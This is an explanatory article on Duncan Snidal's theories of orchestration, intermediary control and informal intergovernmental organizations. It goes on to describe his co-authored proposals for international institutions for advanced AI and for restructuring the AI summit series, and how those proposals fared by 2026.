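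Orchestration means governing indirectly, by enlisting and supporting willing intermediaries without formal control over them. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), for example, has no authority over companies. In the late 1990s it joined Ceres, an American coalition of investors and environmental groups, in building up the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes guidelines for companies' reports on their environmental and social effects. UNEP was the orchestrator, the initiative was the intermediary and the companies were the targets. UNEP could offer the initiative money, advice and the standing of the United Nations, but could not give it orders.

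A governor that delegates also works through someone else, but it grants that party's authority and can set conditions on it or take it back. Political scientists usually analyse delegation with principal-agent theory, which deals with how a principal can keep an agent from pursuing its own aims. An orchestrator cannot use those controls, because its intermediary already had its own authority and may leave, so it has to find a partner whose goals are already much the same as its own.

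The 2015 book used this to suggest that international organizations will orchestrate more often when they lack the means to govern directly and suitable intermediaries are available, and when their member states disagree among themselves or supervise them loosely. Orchestration can also help an organization get around reluctant members by reaching companies or citizens without going through their governments.

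Relying on volunteers seriously limits orchestration. Companies that already care about their reputations may adopt a reporting standard while the worst polluters ignore it. Orchestration can also be hard to distinguish from delegation. If an intermediary gets most of its budget from one organization, that organization may control it as firmly by threatening to withdraw the money as it would with a contract.

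### The governor's dilemma

Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl's next book, *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), focuses on control. A governor uses an intermediary to do something it cannot do itself. The more capable the intermediary is, the more the governor depends on it, and the less believable any threat to dismiss it becomes. But tight control can stop an intermediary from building the expertise or credibility that makes it useful.

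A made-up formula shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the intermediary's competence, from 0 to 1, and suppose the governor can direct a share 1 − 0.8*c* of its efforts. If the governor benefits only from the efforts it directs, the intermediary's value to it is *c*(1 − 0.8*c*). That value rises from 0.17 at a competence of 0.2 to 0.31 at 0.6, then falls to 0.25 at 0.9. But if the two sides want exactly the same thing, the governor loses nothing by giving up control and should choose the most competent intermediary it can find.

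The book also added two arrangements to delegation and orchestration.

| | Governor keeps hierarchical control | Governor gives up hierarchical control |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor grants authority** | Delegation | Trusteeship |
| **Governor enlists authority the intermediary already has** | Co-optation | Orchestration |

An independent central bank is a trustee. A government gives it power over interest rates and does not give it orders, because investors would not believe a promise of low inflation from a bank that politicians could overrule before an election. As a result, the government may face high interest rates when it least wants them.

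None of these arrangements removes the dilemma. A governor unhappy with weak results may loosen its control, find that the intermediary is pursuing its own goals, and tighten control again. The theory therefore explains why governors keep changing arrangements better than it predicts which one they will choose. To predict that choice, an analyst would have to measure competence and control separately, before seeing how the relationship turned out.

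### Informal organizations

States can avoid the problem of controlling a secretariat by not setting one up. Snidal and the political scientist Felicity Vabulas studied this option in *Organization without delegation* (2013). An informal intergovernmental organization is a group of states, such as the G20, that meets regularly and shares goals but has no treaty and no substantial secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal placed such groups in the middle of a range.

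| | Looser arrangements | Informal organization | Formal organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Often tacit or limited to one occasion | Stated openly, but not in a treaty | Set out in a treaty |
| **Members** | May be unclear | Identified states | Identified states with legal rights and duties |
| **Structure** | Occasional contacts | Regular meetings | Regular meetings and a permanent secretariat |

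Some organizations are hard to classify as formal or informal. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki Final Act, has a large permanent staff but no founding treaty. In an earlier conference draft, Vabulas and Snidal called a body informal if it lacked a treaty "and/or" a permanent secretariat, which would include the OSCE. The published definition is stricter, so a count of informal organizations depends partly on which version the researcher uses.

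Their explanation again weighs commitment against autonomy. States should prefer an informal body when they value flexibility over binding promises, want to control information closely, need to act quickly or do not want a bureaucracy. A formal body suits them better when they need credible commitments, or when the work is routine and will last long enough to justify the cost of a staff. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, is well suited to an informal arrangement because its members share sensitive intelligence and may have to intercept a ship at short notice.

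Informal bodies often need formal ones. The G20, for example, cannot carry out most of what its leaders agree on, so it turns to organizations such as the IMF. Vabulas and Snidal therefore saw the two kinds as complements, and did not see informal groups merely as early versions of formal organizations.

Such groups have become more common. Abbott and Biersteker's *Informality in Global Governance* describes formal organizations as one of the dominant means of cooperation between states throughout the twentieth century. Roger (2016) compiled a dataset of formal and informal organizations created since 1950 for *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* and found that informal ones made up a growing share of the total.

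Roger explained the trend differently. He thought that arguments about the advantages of informality gave too little weight to power and domestic politics, and rested on weak evidence. In his account, officials in powerful states prefer informal bodies because these protect their freedom of action, and politicians use them to get round opponents at home. An American president, for example, needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but can join a group like the G20 without its approval.

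The two explanations overlap, since bypassing the legislature is one reason informal bodies are quick. They differ when domestic politics changes but the problem stays the same. Vabulas and Snidal's explanation implies that states should keep choosing the same kind of body, while Roger's implies that a powerful government that loses its majority at home should favor informal bodies more.

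## How did he come to write about advanced AI, and what do the papers propose?

Snidal has co-written two papers on AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers which international bodies the world might need as AI systems become more powerful. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests how to run the AI summits that governments have held since 2023.

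### How he joined the project

Eleven people wrote the 2023 paper. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, and two others had ties to OpenAI. The rest included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political scientists Robert Trager, Allison Carnegie and Margaret Levi. Snidal is listed last because the names after the first three are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed.

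Snidal does not seem to have explained publicly how he came to join them, and no talk or interview of his about AI has come to light. There are a few documented links:

- Ho and colleagues thanked the participants in two "IGOTAI" seminars, in September 2022 and June 2023, which discussed early work for the paper. They did not explain the acronym or list who attended. The first seminar came before the release of ChatGPT, so the project had begun before the surge of interest that followed.
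- Barnhart spoke in October 2020 at an online colloquium that Snidal organised with Andrew Payne, according to OxTalks, Oxford's events listing. She was then at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and her subject was "The Suffragist Peace", not AI.
- Trager left a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, for Oxford, where he co-directs a research group on AI governance. His profile there, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*, gives institutional design as one of his specialisms.
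- Dafoe had earlier directed the AI governance programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In January 2020 Dafoe and Prunkl (2020), in *AI Governance and Ethics*, presented its work at an Oxford seminar.

Trager is perhaps the most likely connection, since he was at Oxford by 2023 and was the senior author of the 2025 memo. This is only an inference, and Barnhart also worked on both papers. The 2023 paper has 51 references, none of them to Snidal's work, so it was not presented as an application of his theories.

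### Why act internationally?

Ho and colleagues used "advanced AI" to mean systems that are highly capable and general purpose. They thought that many countries would miss the benefits of such systems without international help. Few societies can afford to develop them, and companies may not design them for poorer countries' languages or sell them at prices those countries can afford. Conflicting national rules could also discourage developers from exporting them.

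The argument about risk starts from the fact that AI products and their effects cross borders, so a government can regulate its own developers strictly and still suffer from a system built or misused elsewhere. Researchers had already shown that AI for discovering drugs could also come up with dangerous chemicals. Governments may also hesitate to regulate because they fear their companies will fall behind foreign rivals.

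The problem could grow as training becomes cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and far more groups could afford to build one. Ho and colleagues suggested that states might then have to consider controls on inputs such as chips, though such controls would also hinder harmless uses.

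They listed eight tasks for international bodies, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance, and found that existing bodies were doing only a few of them. They then grouped the tasks into four model institutions.

| Model | Purpose | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
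| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Financial Action Task Force |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI systems safer | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion project |

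### The Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission is the model that governments have come closest to building. Ho and colleagues expected it to struggle because there was so little research to assess, whereas a recent IPCC assessment was written by 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues also worried that, although broad membership would make the Commission's findings more legitimate, governments might press for conclusions that suited them. One remedy was to copy the IPCC, where governments approve a summary line by line but cannot make it contradict the scientists' full report. Even so, they thought smaller and less formal panels might cope better with the speed of change.

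Versions of both now exist. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) through the summit series, and two members of its secretariat, Claire Dennis and Benjamin Prud'homme, also co-wrote the 2025 memo. That year UN members voted to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* by MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute. The panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

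The panel may still struggle to reach agreement. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects earlier doubts about the IPCC as a model for AI. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international assessments, and researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need.

### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

The Governance Organization would mainly set standards, but it might also check whether states followed them. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter body would review each country's rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The most intrusive option would be to inspect large data centres, roughly as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

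To give states a reason to join, Ho and colleagues suggested that members could refuse to import AI from countries the organization had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without international aviation certification. They also saw that setting standards is slow and that deciding which systems to cover would be difficult. Billions of people already used AI, and a frontier model could be outdated and widely available within a year.

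No such organization exists, and the largest powers have not moved far towards one. The UN's proposals of September 2024 included an AI office but left enforcement for later, the newsletter Transformer reported. The United States endorsed a voluntary declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 but still opposed formal global structures, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China had announced a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but its delegate did not mention it in his remarks there, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an AI policy institute.

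Thirteen companies joined a set of voluntary commitments at New Delhi, according to *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine Organiser. The commitments create some shared expectations, but there is no international body to check that companies meet them.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would buy or develop advanced systems and share them with countries that the market serves badly. Gavi does something similar when it negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. Ho and colleagues also suggested, more speculatively, that access could be a reward for states that accept safety rules.

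Access alone does little for a country that lacks reliable internet, trained staff or businesses able to use the technology, so they doubted that the Collaborative would be the best way to spend development money. Wider access could also spread danger, because a system that finds software weaknesses for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers.

Governments have so far offered pledges and national schemes. At New Delhi, 22 countries signed a charter on spreading access to AI, which Organiser described as non-binding. According to IAPS, the United States announced a Tech Corps (a version of the Peace Corps for technical assistance with AI) and a programme to connect foreign companies to American AI technology. Such schemes may widen access, but they do not let the recipients run them jointly, as the Collaborative would.

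### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project would be a large joint laboratory with its own computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse that access, since outsiders could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues pointed out that researchers can develop many safety tests through a model's ordinary interface. Studying its inner workings requires the model itself, but perhaps not the newest one. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems, so Ho and colleagues proposed joint appointments to reduce this problem.

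The nearest equivalent is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When Velasco and colleagues described it in January 2025, it linked the institutes of nine countries and the European AI Office for research and testing. It lets national bodies work together but is not a shared laboratory.

### New bodies or existing ones?

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions, including the 2023 paper's Commission. They warned that plans modelled on organizations from decades ago may underestimate how much world politics has changed, because states now often prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies.

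In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) used this to argue directly against putting new institutions first. They cited Ho and colleagues on the risks of AI but thought strengthening existing bodies was more desirable and more realistic. The United States and China each see AI as a source of advantage, and American restrictions on chip exports have further damaged trust. Existing bodies also overlap, so companies can already choose whichever forum suits them, and new ones could make this worse.

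They added that the usual precedents had advantages that AI lacks. The IAEA dates from 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and a consensus on the danger of nuclear weapons helped it. Roberts and colleagues preferred to build on bodies such as the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that already does expert work on AI. They suggested that the more representative G20 could ask the OECD to take on particular projects, as it had on international tax, because some states might ignore the OECD's work if they see it as mainly European.

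The two papers differ mainly over where governments should put their effort first. Ho and colleagues wrote that "existing or new institutions" could fill the roles they described, and Roberts and colleagues accepted that new bodies might sometimes fill gaps.

Later events partly support both. Roberts and colleagues thought a UN expert body would be desirable but doubted it was viable, and the UN has since created one. They were also sceptical of an IAEA for AI, and nothing like it has appeared. Existing bodies have a mixed record too. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues reported that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools.

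### The proposals for the AI summits

The 2025 memo was about improving the existing series of international AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain organised the second in 2024. The summits produced a declaration on the safety of advanced AI and voluntary commitments from leading companies. But each host chose the guests and the agenda, and France expected more than 90 countries at the third summit, in Paris, compared with 28 participants at Bletchley. Velasco and colleagues feared that the series would lose its focus on advanced AI. They defined advanced AI as general-purpose or specialized systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available, whereas the 2023 definition had covered only general-purpose systems.

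The memo has thirty authors. Four are listed as primary authors, and Snidal is listed first among five other "main co-authors", which suggests he had a substantial role. But the memo includes a notice that "authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation", so it is not safe to attribute any single proposal to him. It cites two scholarly works, neither of them his, and has no reference list. His biographical note in the memo does not mention AI.

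The main proposal was to divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and its members would be the countries with the most AI capability or expertise. The memo suggested sixteen possible members, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The authors hoped that a small group could reach agreements while the wider meeting kept the summit series legitimate.

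They proposed a small team that would stay in place from one summit to the next and work alongside the host's own staff. It could keep records and follow up on promises. They decided against a full secretariat because it would cost more and might weaken the interest of political leaders, who put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it. The result would still be an informal body, like those Snidal had studied with Vabulas.

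Hosting would rotate among regions, and Track 1 countries within a region would bid for it two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together. A committee of Track 1 members would set that track's agenda, and the host would set the agenda for Track 2. The main summit would be annual, with a smaller technical meeting between summits.

Some of these proposals conflict. The authors wanted rotation to make hosting more diverse, but their list of possible Track 1 members has no African or Latin American country, so neither region could host unless the list grew. They also gave the committee control of the Track 1 agenda and the host final authority over what its summit produced, without explaining who would prevail if the two disagreed.

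### What happened to the proposals

Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, that the series had grown but still depended on informal arrangements.

| Subject | Proposal in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Separate tracks for advanced AI and the public interest | The follow-up again called for two tracks |
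| Secretariat | A small continuing team | Still ad hoc |
| Hosts | Selection two years ahead | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Agenda | Shared planning by three hosts and a Track 1 committee | Hosts still in control |
| Meetings | Annual summits with technical meetings in between | Summits in 2025 and 2026; the follow-up again called for technical meetings |

Most of the growth has been of the kind the memo proposed for Track 2. The New Delhi summit drew 300,000 people, Brookings reported, whereas the first summit was a closed event about AI risks. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), 89 countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which covered topics such as skills, access and energy efficiency.

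Others have begun some of the work that the memo assigned to a secretariat. Ahead of the 2027 summit in Geneva, Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, researchers and campaigners, promised in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) to track whether participants keep their summit commitments. It can publicise failures, but it has no mandate from the governments concerned.

It is hard to tell how much the memo influenced the changes that did happen. Its authors had access to the organisers. Trager and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, met Indian policymakers before the New Delhi event, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi*. But governments may have had their own reasons for holding annual summits and choosing hosts earlier.

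Snidal is not among the follow-up's fourteen authors. His absence is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because only ten of the original thirty authors took part, and none of the other four in his group of main co-authors did.
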